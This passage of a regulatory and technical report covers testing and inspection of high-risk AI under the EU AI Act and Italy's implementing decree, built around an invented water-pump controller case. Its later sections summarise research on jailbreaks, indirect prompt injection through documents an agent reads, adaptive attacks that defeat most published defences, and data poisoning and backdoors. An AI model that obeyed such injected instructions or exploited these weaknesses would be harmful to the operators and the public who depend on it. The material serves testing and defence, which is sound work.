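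Suppose the controller has to recognise a burst main and reduce the pressure, and that mains burst on 4 of the 2,000 days in the test records. A model that never recognises a burst is right on 99.8 percent of days but useless. The provider therefore has to choose a better measure, such as the share of bursts the model catches, and decide how to weigh missed bursts against false alarms, which reduce the pressure unnecessarily and lead operators to ignore warnings.

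The third choice is the test data. Records from mild years will make a controller that has never dealt with a hard frost look better than it is. The fourth choice is the pass mark. If the provider compares the controller with human operators, it must decide whether to use the average operator or the best one. Each choice involves a judgement about who should bear which risk, and a provider can make all four in its own favour without falsifying any figure. The AI Act requires the provider to justify its choice of measures in the technical documentation, so an inspector should look for these judgements there.

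Robustness is just as vague a requirement. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that the word means little until a provider states what has to stay stable and which disturbances the system has to withstand. They compare two medical systems that use similar image-recognition models. One group of researchers tested a kidney cancer system against six kinds of deliberate attack. Another group trained a tuberculosis system on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups could report on "robustness", but resistance to attack doesn't show how well a system works on X-rays from another country, or vice versa.

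For the pump controller, a usable statement might be that pressure in every district stays within fixed limits when any two sensors fail or report false values. An inspector can test this, unlike a claim such as "the system is robust."

The wording fits AI agents even less well. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict and no single answer is correct. They think robustness comes closest to what people want from an agent but is hard to achieve in practice. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) likewise lists open-ended robustness among seven gaps in applying the high-risk rules to generative AI. The assistant that drafts pump schedules has this problem, because several schedules may be acceptable on the same day.

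A provider that builds on another company's model may also struggle to get the technical information it needs from that model's developer. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, after working with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a list of questions for checking a recruitment system against the Act. Article 25 will help to some extent because it requires a written agreement on the information and technical access that the developer must give. Under the 2026 amendments, authorities will be able to fine companies that breach this duty.

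### Flexible wording or fixed thresholds

Those who defend flexible wording argue that high-risk systems vary too much for a single error rate to suit a pump controller, a credit scorer and an exam marker. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work". Thresholds written into law also become outdated when attacks change every few months, and providers can tune a system to pass a known test without making it any safer.

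The main argument for thresholds is that without them, each provider sets its own pass mark and has a commercial reason to set it low. Two inspectors can reach opposite conclusions about the same product, and a company appealing against a fine can argue that nobody told it what "appropriate" meant. Small suppliers also suffer because they can't easily afford legal advice on what the word requires. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to concentrate on procedure and leave the hard choices to providers and, ultimately, the authorities. They also cite the principle that essential requirements in EU product law should be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even where no standard exists, though Article 15 is arguably not that precise.

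*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) translates robustness into questions such as whether the provider has stress-tested the system, monitors it for drift and has deliberately introduced faults. An inspector can answer these from the provider's records. But because the questions cover procedures rather than results, a provider could truthfully answer yes to all of them even if the system performed badly in the stress test.

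Tamponi and colleagues propose layered standards instead. General standards would set common terms, standards for each field would list the disturbances that matter there, and a public collection of methods would keep both up to date. The main objection is the time and expert labour this would require, since CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 with only the general standards to write.

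The proposal is most convincing in fields that already have physical limits. Water engineers know how much pressure a pipe can bear and how low the pressure can fall before dirty groundwater gets in. A regulator could set those limits for every controller and let each provider choose its own model and measures of accuracy. Recruitment has no such physical limits, so inspectors there will probably have to rely more on the provider's written reasons.

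### A worked example: poisoned data at the waterworks

Article 15 requires, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning. Such measures are clearly appropriate for a controller that learns from years of stored sensor readings and can burst a main. The table gives a requirement for each verb, and all its figures are invented.

| Verb | Requirement | Evidence | Pass criterion |
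|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Only named staff can change stored readings, and every batch gets a digital fingerprint on arrival | Access list, change log, fingerprints | Every batch used in training matches its fingerprint |
| Detect | The provider compares readings with an independent source before each training run | Results of a trial with 50 planted manipulations | The check finds at least 45 |
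| Respond | A suspicious batch blocks the release of the new model | Record of a drill | No release before a named engineer has resolved the alarm |
| Resolve | The provider can restore the last clean model | Timed drill | The old model is running within four hours |
| Control | A simple limiter without AI overrides unsafe pump speeds | Simulator runs with models trained on the manipulations that the check missed | Pressure never leaves the safe range |

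The independent source matters because a fingerprint cannot expose a reading that an intruder falsified at the sensor. Electricity bills would be a good source, because pumps generally use more power when they move more water, and the power company keeps its own meter records. An attacker would have to falsify both the sensor readings and the power company's records so that they matched.

For the trial, somebody outside the data team prepares 50 doctored copies of the records. In one copy, for example, night-time flow in a single district might be 5 percent too low. The data team runs its usual checks without knowing what has changed. A few untouched copies are mixed in to test whether the team raises an alarm every time.

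The pass mark of 45 is a judgement, and the provider should have to defend it. A lower mark might be acceptable if the limiter is very reliable, and a higher one might be needed if the controller serves a hospital. The pressure criterion allows no exceptions because a breach could hurt people. It is achievable because the limiter works the same way whatever the model has learned. The limiter therefore also gives some protection against a backdoor whose trigger never comes up in the simulator.

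A provider that finds 40 of the 50 manipulations fails, even if its documentation is complete. One that finds 47 passes for that version of the model and has to repeat the detection and simulator tests after retraining. A small supplier may describe this on the simplified form that the Commission has to prepare, but must still meet the same pass marks.

These criteria would miss an attacker who only wants to waste the company's money. Doctored records could train the model to run the pumps at expensive hours while keeping pressure within the safe range, so the limiter would not intervene. Nobody would be hurt, but Article 15 also covers attacks that alter a system's performance. The provider should therefore add a limit on electricity use, for example no more than 10 percent above what the last clean model would have used on the same day.

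## Carrying out an inspection, from the first report to the fine

The legal basis for inspecting an AI system in Italy is Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, which gives the ACN powers to demand documents, inspect companies, order corrections and impose fines. The decree appeared in issue 234 of the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official journal, on 8 October and has been in force since 23 October. The Italian government had drafted it by June and changed parts of it before publication, including by raising several fines. The articles on inspections seem to have kept their numbers. In both the draft and Studio Cataldi's account of the published text, Articles 14 to 16 cover the ACN's supervision, Article 18 covers complaints and Articles 19 to 25 cover penalties.

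### Rules that are still missing

The decree leaves much of the procedure to later rules. The June draft provided for these:

- a regulation from the Prime Minister on how the ACN inspects companies and issues orders
- a decree by the ACN's director general, agreed with AgID, on the register of AI in critical infrastructure
- another decree by the director general on handling complaints
- a regulation under the ACN's founding law on the steps and time limits for its fines
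- a decree from the Prime Minister on calculating the cost of inspections that find a non-compliant product, due within 90 days, which means by 21 January 2027

Legal commentaries from October and November do not describe any of these rules as complete. No one appears to have reported an ACN inspection under the AI Act either. On 30 November, Legal 500's *Diritto Intelligente* (2026) said the first decisions had yet to be published but were expected sooner than most companies have planned for. The lack of cases is unsurprising because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

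An invented case set in spring 2028 illustrates the steps. A German supplier with a branch in Milan has sold its pump controller to a private water company in an Italian hill town. The supplier first marketed this type of controller in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.

### How a case begins

The ACN can open a case on its own initiative or after a report of a serious incident, a complaint or a report from another authority. Key4biz lists the same four routes in its account of the text the cabinet finally approved. Under the June draft, a product safety authority must promptly tell the ACN if, for example, it finds AI in a lift.

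Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain under Article 85, whether or not they are a customer. The ACN may reject a complaint that is clearly unfounded. It must take the others into account, but the complainant cannot require it to inspect. Customers of banks and insurers can also take a dispute to the financial sector's arbitration bodies.

In April, a resident of the upper streets writes to the ACN that her taps ran almost dry on four nights in March and that the water was brown in the mornings. She encloses the water company's reply that "the system is adapting to new demand". Neither the supplier nor the water company has reported an incident, because neither thought brown water was serious enough. Her letter contains little technical detail, but it gives the dates, which an inspector can compare with the controller's logs.

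Cases often fail at this stage because of delay. The AI Act requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, so logs from March could be deleted in September. The case officer should request the logs on the day the complaint arrives, before deciding whether to inspect.

### What the register can reveal

High-risk AI in critical infrastructure goes into a national register instead of the public EU database. Annex VIII of the AI Act requires each entry to include the provider, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and a copy of the declaration of conformity. The June draft also required the ACN to coordinate the register with the national contact point for the resilience of critical services.

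The register entry for the pump controller confirms who made it and that the supplier signed a declaration in January, but it does not show which version of the model is running. The register has no field for a digital fingerprint, a short code that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does. The ACN could request fingerprints in its decree on the register, but a supplier might object that Italian law cannot add duties to those in the AI Act.

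The ACN's other records may fill part of the gap. As Legal 500 points out, many companies have already registered with the agency under NIS2, for different reasons and possibly with a different account of their systems. Here, the water company's NIS2 filing mentions a cloud connection that the supplier uses to maintain its equipment. The AI register does not list this connection. The inspector now knows that somebody in Germany can change the model remotely.

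### Requests for documents

Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as their tasks require it. *Regolamento (UE) 2019/1020 del Parlamento europeo e del Consiglio* (2019), the law on checking products across the EU market, gives them more general powers, including the power to ask about the supply chain and about other products with the same technical features.

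A useful request names the version and the period. For the pump controller, the inspector asks for:

- the test report for each version installed since January
- the record of every retraining, with the data used
- the controller's logs and the operators' notes for the four nights
- the contract terms on who may change the model, and when

The Milan branch replies with a brochure, the declaration and the instructions for use. It has never held the technical file, which is at head office in Stuttgart. Legal 500 warns that the local company often has the least documentation, although it will face the inspections and fines. It adds, from experience of data protection and cybersecurity inspections, that neglected local records tend to decide the outcome much more often than the policies approved at headquarters.

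An inspector can avoid some of this trouble by writing to the provider and sending the branch a copy. A provider outside the EU must have appointed an authorised representative in the EU who keeps the documents available. A company that answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover.

The file from Stuttgart arrives eight days later and looks good. Version 2.1 of the model kept the pressure within safe limits in every test in which two sensors failed. An inspector who checked only the documents would close the case here.

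### Whether the ACN can arrive unannounced

Commentators differ on whether the ACN can make ordinary inspections without notice. Legal 500 writes that the agency can inspect without notice and mentions no limit. Studio Cataldi links unannounced checks to tests in real-world conditions, in which a provider tries out a high-risk system outside the laboratory before selling it.

The disagreement comes from Article 15 of the decree. In the June draft, paragraph 2 allows remote or on-site inspections "anche senza preavviso" (even without notice), but only for real-world tests. Paragraph 1, which covers ordinary supervision, does not contain these words, but it gives the ACN all the powers in Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, including unannounced on-site inspections under Article 14(4)(d). Article 74(5) of the AI Act allows authorities to use this power remotely as well. Key4biz confirms that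 the text approved by the cabinet still relied on Regulation 2019/1020.

The ACN can therefore carry out ordinary inspections unannounced too. Paragraph 2 is still necessary, because a system under test is not yet on the market and the powers over marketed products might not cover it. Article 60 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities a separate power to inspect such tests without notice, and paragraph 2 does this for Italy.

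A company's lawyer could reply that the government mentioned surprise visits in one paragraph and so must have meant to exclude them from the other, but this argument is weak because Article 14 sets the minimum powers that every member state must grant. Challenging how the ACN used the power is more promising. Article 14 requires proportionality, and it lets each country decide whether inspectors act on their own authority, through another public body or with a court's permission. The missing regulation on inspections may add conditions of this kind. Until it appears, the ACN would be wise to cite Article 15(1) of the decree and Article 14(4)(d) of the EU regulation in the inspection order. An order based on Article 15(2) would invite an appeal if the system is already on sale.

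### Which version is on the pumps

Two ACN inspectors and a water engineer visit the waterworks unannounced. The June draft also provides for coordination with the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, who have long experience of entering premises and securing records, though the engineer is probably more useful on a visit about pump software.

The inspectors first compute the fingerprint of the model file on the live controller and find that it does not match the one in the test report. On 26 February, the supplier retrained the model because a housing estate had opened, then installed the new version, 2.4, overnight through the cloud connection. The waterworks has been running it since. The duty engineer knew there had been an update but not that the model had changed.

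A remote inspection might have missed this, because a remote inspector sees the copy that the company chooses to connect, and the supplier could have connected version 2.1 in good faith. Reading logs or querying a system from Rome does save time, and it is often enough for a chatbot that every customer reaches through the same website.

Retraining does not always require a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, the AI Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. The Stuttgart file contains such a plan, which allows retraining whenever demand changes, provided the supplier repeats the sensor test each time. The supplier cannot produce a test report for any version after 2.1, so the exemption does not cover version 2.4.

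### Technical tests

The inspectors load a copy of version 2.4 into a simulator of the water network to avoid experimenting on pumps that supply a town. They replay the four nights in March, and the simulated pressure in the upper streets falls below the safe minimum on all four.

They then run both versions through the same 200 simulated nights, each with two false sensor readings. Version 2.1 stays within the safe range every night, while version 2.4 leaves it on 31 nights, or 15.5 percent. The controller has a simple limiter that overrides the model when pressure is too high, but not when it is too low. Version 2.1 never needed a lower limit in the original tests.

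The logs also show that one sensor reported falsely high pressure on each of the four nights, which led the model to slow the pumps. Because the connection had no authentication, the inspectors cannot tell whether the sensor was faulty or an intruder sent the readings. An order is still possible, because Article 15 of the AI Act covers both possibilities and a lower limit would have protected the upper streets in either case. The missing authentication is a separate security failure, whether or not there was an intruder in March.

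The result would mean little if the supplier had picked the nights or provided a demonstration copy. Regulation 2019/1020 addresses this problem for products on general sale by allowing authorities to obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. For instance, an inspector could take out an ordinary subscription to a recruitment tool and test what paying customers receive.

### Source code as a last resort

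Under Article 74(13) of the AI Act, an authority can see the source code of a high-risk system only if it makes a reasoned request and needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. The authority must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

The ACN could not meet these conditions in the pump case, because the simulator has already shown that the limiter has no lower limit. It might meet them if the limiter worked on some nights but not others and neither the documents nor further tests explained why. An inspector who requests the code in the first letter gives the company an easy reason to refuse.

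Inspectors also learn less from the source code of an AI system than from that of ordinary software. The code can show how a limiter works or how the supplier filtered its training data, but not whether the weights contain a backdoor. Article 74(13) does not mention weights, but to get a copy of the model, the inspector can use the power in Regulation 2019/1020 to examine embedded software and product samples.

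Suppliers are likely to object that their code is secret. Article 52 of Decree 179 extends trade secret protection to algorithms, model architectures and training configurations. This strengthens suppliers' position against competitors, but it does not allow them to refuse an authority that has met the conditions in Article 74. The authority must keep what it receives confidential and secure, because a cyber agency's collection of companies' models would be an attractive target for attackers.

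Employees are less able than inspectors to check automated decisions. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Algoritmi come segreti commerciali, poteri authorities e formazione* criticises the June draft for promising workers an intelligible explanation of these decisions while protecting the algorithms behind them as trade secrets. The two rules are compatible if an employer can explain a decision without revealing the code. But if the explanation is wrong, the worker may be unable to find out, and an inspector may be the only outsider who can.

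### Choosing the right order

Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act cover different situations, and an order based on the wrong one is open to challenge.

| Situation | Article | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The system breaks the Act and endangers health, safety or rights | 79 | The authority orders correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most |
| The provider wrongly classified the system as not high-risk | 80 | The authority orders it to meet the high-risk rules, and can fine a provider that was trying to avoid them |
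| The Commission or another member state objects to a national measure | 81 | The Commission decides whether the measure was justified |
| The system complies but is still dangerous | 82 | The authority orders the company to remove the danger |
| The declaration, CE marking, registration or technical file is missing | 83 | The authority orders the company to put this right, and can restrict or withdraw the system if it does not |

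Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also takes back systems that customers already have. Article 82 is useful because a supplier can follow every procedure and still sell a dangerous pump controller.

Before issuing an order, the authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to comment. If there is an urgent danger to health or safety, it can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. Since low pressure can contaminate the water, the ACN uses the urgent route under Article 79. Its order requires the supplier to:

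- take version 2.4 off the pumps within 24 hours and let the water company run them on conventional automation
- add a lower pressure limit that works whatever the model recommends
- secure the sensor connection so that the controller rejects readings from unknown sources
- repeat the two-sensor test on every new version before installation, and record its fingerprint
- make the same corrections for all other customers in the EU, and send the ACN the evidence within 15 working days

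The fourth requirement matters most in the long run. Without it, the supplier could fix version 2.4, pass a second inspection and install an untested version 2.5 a month later.

The supplier asks for a hearing and argues that version 2.1 was safe. The ACN replies that nobody was running version 2.1. It also informs the Commission and the other member states, because waterworks in Austria and Slovenia use the same controller. Three weeks later the inspectors return, compute the fingerprint again and repeat the simulation on the corrected version.

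If the supplier had missed the deadline, the ACN could have provisionally banned or withdrawn the controller in Italy. If neither the Commission nor another member state objected within three months, the measure would count as justified throughout the EU, and the other member states would have to restrict the controller too.

### The maximum fine

The published decree sets higher maximum fines than the June draft for several kinds of company. *AI Act—Italy's Implementing Legislation*, an October 2026 article on the legal commentary website Mondaq, lists the final amounts. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

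| Breach | June draft | Published decree |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| Duties of providers, including Article 15 | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of importers | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties of distributors | €7 million or 1% | €15 million or 3% |
| General duties of those who use high-risk systems | €1 million or 0.5% | €15 million or 3% |
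| Transparency, such as labelling AI content | €5 million or 1.5% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% |

With this change, the water company's maximum fine for ignoring the instructions for use or leaving nobody in charge of the controller would be 15 times what the draft proposed. Key4biz still reported in August that several Italian maximums were below those in the AI Act, so a company that assessed its risk from summaries published that summer should reassess it.

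The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the supplier's turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage determines the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million. For a supplier with a turnover of €400 million, 3 percent is €12 million, so the maximum is €15 million. For a supplier with a turnover of €800 million, the maximum is 3 percent, or €24 million.

For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures is the maximum fine instead. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000 for the same breach. The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act would have extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, with fewer than 750 employees, so a mid-sized supplier should check the current wording of Article 99.

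The maximum fine also depends on whose turnover the ACN counts. The June draft uses the turnover of "the company or entity" in its latest approved accounts. If the final text kept this wording, a subsidiary could argue that the ACN must ignore the rest of its group. For a subsidiary with a turnover of €60 million in a group with €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €15 million on the subsidiary's figures and €300 million on the group's. The ACN could answer that the AI Act refers to worldwide turnover and that Italy cannot define it more narrowly.

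These are maximums, and the ACN has not yet issued decisions from which to estimate a typical fine. The agency must consider factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, and whether the company cooperated. For minor breaches, Article 22 allows it to order the company to stop, or to publish a statement naming the company if the breach has already ended. Under the June draft, a company that disobeys such an order faces a fine up to a third higher than for the original breach, within the same maximum.

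### From the charge to publication

The correction order and the fine are separate decisions. To impose a fine, the ACN must first set out its charges and then give reasons for its decision. Italy's general law on administrative fines, Law 689/1981, applies where the decree has no rule of its own. It gives a company 30 days to send a written defence and ask for a hearing.

Under Law 689/1981, an authority that does not charge a company on the spot normally has 90 days from establishing the breach to notify the company, or 360 days if the company is abroad. Unless the ACN's own rules set different limits, an agency that takes too long to write its report can lose the ability to impose a fine. Studio Cataldi notes that the decree excludes the general law's option of closing a case early by paying a reduced amount.

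The ACN then publishes an extract of its decision on its website and records any appeal next to it. Under the June draft, it removes the company's name if publishing it could create a cybersecurity risk, interfere with a criminal investigation or cause disproportionate harm. The ACN would probably remove the name in the pump case, since an attacker could use the decision to find waterworks with a weak controller. Other waterworks still need to know about the weakness, and the ACN can use its register to find those in Italy and warn them privately.

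### Where the money goes

Under the June draft, income from the ACN's fines enters the state budget and then returns to the budget line that funds the agency. It goes first to the ACN's work under Law 132/2025 and the decree. If the Gazzetta text keeps this rule, fines could pay for inspectors at an agency that has received no additional money for AI.

There is a good argument for letting an agency keep the fines it collects, because companies that break the rules, rather than taxpayers, would pay for supervision. But a fine brings in money and a correction order does not, so an agency short of staff might start to prefer breaches that are easy to prove at companies that can afford to pay. It could earn more from a multinational's missing paperwork than from a difficult investigation into a small supplier's unsafe pump controller.

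Courts can overturn an unjustified fine, but nobody can appeal when the ACN fails to carry out an inspection. Income from fines is also too irregular to pay permanent salaries. Parliament could remove the incentive by giving the ACN a fixed budget for AI supervision and sending the fines to the general treasury.

### When an omission becomes a crime

A different decree, number 160 of 9 September 2026, added Article 437-bis to the Italian penal code, with effect from 30 September. Mondaq (2026) distinguishes four offences, all involving high-risk AI systems:

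- Deliberately omitting the required technical security measures or human oversight when designing, training, producing or marketing a system carries one to five years in prison if it endangers life or safety, and two to eight if it endangers the security of the state.
- Unlawfully altering a system carries two to six years, or three to ten where state security is at risk.
- Omitting the measures through gross negligence carries a reduced sentence.
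- A professional user who intentionally omits human oversight also commits an offence if this creates the same kinds of danger.

The offence requires danger, but nobody has to be hurt. In the pump case, a prosecutor could argue that the supplier was grossly negligent when it skipped a safety test that its own documents required. The water company's night operator would be harder to convict, because carelessness with alarms is not intentional omission of oversight. If an intruder falsified the sensor readings, a court would have to decide whether this altered the AI system or only gave it false data.

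A defence lawyer could also argue that nobody can commit the offence by omission before December 2027. The offence already exists, but it concerns security measures that the law requires, and the AI Act will not require them for high-risk systems until then. Someone who tampers with a system could not use this defence.

Inspectors need to recognise when a case has become criminal. Italian officials who learn of a criminal offence through their work must report it to the prosecutor. Once signs of a crime appear, they must also collect evidence under the rules of criminal procedure, including those that protect the rights of the defence. If the ACN's team keeps questioning the supplier's engineers as though this were still an ordinary inspection, a court may refuse to admit their answers.

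The company can be liable too, with a penalty of 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A quota is usually worth about €258 to €1,549, so the penalty is roughly €155,000 to €1.55 million. Courts can also ban the company from public contracts, which could hurt a supplier of waterworks more than the penalty.

The criminal penalty might save the supplier money, because in the June draft the ACN's fines apply "unless the conduct constitutes a crime". If the final decree keeps this clause, the supplier could argue that skipping the test was a crime and that the ACN cannot fine it. It would then face at most about €1.55 million instead of €15 million, although its managers could go to prison. The ACN could answer that the managers committed the crime while the company breached the AI Act, and an Italian court will probably have to decide.

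## Testing whether an AI system withstands errors and attacks

In the hypothetical inspection, version 2.1 of the pump model kept the pressure within safe limits on all 200 simulated nights. This is encouraging, but 200 nights are only a sample, and nobody chose the false sensor readings to do as much damage as possible. To get stronger evidence, a tester first describes the assumed attacker, chooses a harm to count and selects one version to test without further changes. The tester then tries ordinary faults and unfamiliar data, followed by attacks that adapt to the system's defences, and finally reports the result and how uncertain it is.

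### Attacker, harm and version

A claim that a system resists attack means little until the tester specifies what the attacker knows, what they can access and how often they can try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. At the first, white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights. At the other two, both black-box, the attacker can only send queries, and gets back either the model's scores for each possible answer or just the answer. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker understands the defence and has plenty of computing power, as is usual in computer security.

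A tester of the water company's assistant, which reads contractors' reports and drafts pump schedules, might assume that the attacker is a contractor who can write anything in a report, cannot see the assistant's instructions and can submit 100 reports before anyone notices. The tester should also allow for practice, because the 100-report limit applies only to the live system, and a contractor who can rent the same language model can practise on it thousands of times.

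The tester has to define harm as something countable, such as a draft schedule that takes a pump out of service without an engineer's request. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a stricter definition. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from the user. A program checked the action and a language model graded the answer. Counting harmful actions alone would have produced higher success rates, so figures from tests with different definitions are not comparable. Automatic graders also make mistakes, which is why Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

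To identify the exact version tested, testers need to record the fingerprint of the model's weights, along with its instructions, tools, filters and settings. Results can differ between variants of the same model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a collection of attacks on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, 30 percent succeeded against the variant that reasons before answering and 35 percent against the one that does not.

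### Ordinary faults and unfamiliar data

The simplest measure is accuracy on altered inputs. The tester takes cases with known correct answers, alters the inputs in ways that happen in practice, and counts how many the system still gets right.

Suppose a tester simulates 400 burst mains to check whether the pump model recognises them. With clean data, the model recognises 380, or 95 percent. With one pressure sensor stuck at its last reading, it recognises 340, or 85 percent. With data from a harder frost than any in its training records, it recognises only 260, or 65 percent. These invented figures average about 82 percent, which would hide the problem with frost, so the tester should report each condition separately, along with the number of false alarms.

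The waterworks' maintenance log is a good source of realistic faults, such as sensors that drop out, report late or gradually drift upwards. The tester tries these faults singly and in pairs, then increases the disturbance until the system fails. This shows how much margin the system has, and whether the limiter and the operators take over in time.

### A test plan from the legal requirements

The 2025 proposal *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* can help a tester check that the plan is complete. It groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems under 11 requirements and breaks each into verification methods. These methods are either controls, which are procedures or safeguards that an assessor can inspect, or tests, which measure how the system behaves. Each method targets the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. The proposal lists seven methods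 for robustness and accuracy under Article 15. This report adds the waterworks examples in the last column.

| Method | Type | Target | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Test | Processes | Simulate a large fire during a heatwave |
| Drift detection | Test | Data, processes | Feed in demand from a growing town and see whether an alarm goes off |
| Deliberate faults | Test | Processes | Disconnect a sensor in a copy of the live system |
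| Spare components | Control | Processes, product | Confirm that a backup controller is installed |
| Red teaming (simulated attacks) | Test | Processes, product | Ask specialists to mislead the model |
| Handover to a person | Control | Processes, product | Confirm that an operator can take over the pumps |
| Calibration | Test | Model | Check that bursts rated 90 percent likely occur about 90 percent of the time |

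Researchers in Luxembourg and Sweden developed the proposal and are trying it with the vehicle maker Scania, on an AI system that looks for cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles. The classification helps engineers, lawyers and inspectors see which evidence is missing. Its weakness is that it puts all attacks on the system under one entry, red teaming, and sets no minimum effort or skill, so replaying a public list of old attacks for an afternoon would count.

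Official guidance on testing does not fully close this gap. NIST's draft from early 2026, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated tests with fixed questions. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explicitly excludes red teaming.

### A guarantee for small changes

Ideally, nobody would have to search for attacks, because a proof would rule them out. Mathematicians can prove something of this kind for small changes to an input. If x is the input, f(x) the system's output and r the size of the largest change covered, the guarantee is:

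f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The guarantee means that no altered input x′ within a distance r of the original changes the output, whereas a test can try only some of these inputs.

The best-known way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced for images in 2019. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each and adopts the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input cannot overturn it. When there are only two possible answers, the guaranteed distance is:

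r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose the noise on the pressure readings is 0.1 bar and 99 percent of the copies give the answer "burst". Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, r is about 0.23 bar, counted across all sensors together. The tester estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The guarantee is useful against slightly inaccurate sensors, but an intruder who can make a sensor report any value can change the readings by more than 0.23 bar.

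Language models are harder to test by adding noise to their inputs. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) attributes this partly to the inputs being separate pieces of text rather than points on a continuous scale. A tester can add 0.1 bar to a pressure reading but cannot add a little noise to the word "pump". The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning, since deleting "not" from "do not stop pump 3" reverses the instruction, and an attacker may insert whole paragraphs. A language model can also express the same harmless answer in thousands of ways, so a test cannot require the output to stay the same. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text, for example by hiding or replacing random words, but *CluCERT* (2025) describes its use there as limited. The evidence for the assistant must therefore come from people and programs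 that try to break it.

### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to break the system. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The earlier tests had typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs with little computing time. In the new tests, a person or program tried an attack, then revised it to suit that defence based on the system's response.

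When the attacks were adapted, their success rate rose above 90 percent against most of the 12 defences. Two defences that help a model keep track of its user's real instructions let through as little as 1 percent of the fixed attacks but more than 95 percent of the adapted ones. Against a model trained on examples of known attacks, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Three of the four filters that screen text for attacks failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 percent of the time.

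More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. On selected scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This suggests that a test without people will miss attacks. It does not prove that a typical human tester is better than the program, because the human result combines the efforts of many people.

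Few attackers of a small company's chatbot probably have this much time and access, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But this supports only the claim that a defence stops attackers who do not adapt, which is much weaker than an attack success rate near zero suggests.

### Two public competitions

Competitions produce far more ideas for attacks than one team could. In one competition in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, in fields such as finance and healthcare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) records about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which more than 60,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of task. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent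 for attacks typed directly into the chat. An assistant that reads contractors' reports is exposed to these hidden attacks.

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe concerned only hidden instructions. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, participants beat Opus at least once in 35 percent of the scenarios that counted towards the final results (13 of 37). An inspector who sees an attack success rate in a provider's file should therefore ask what it is a percentage of.

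Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none that had succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 worked on Opus. Attacks that succeed against a strong model are therefore especially useful for testing weaker ones.

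Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, though more skilled participants could presumably have achieved higher rates.

Several defences in a row seem to help. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a contest with 217 active players. About 98 percent completed the introductory task, but only about 34 percent solved the last one, which had defences at several steps.

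### What 300 failed attacks can establish

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts, all with the same probability p of success, and every one fails. The chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

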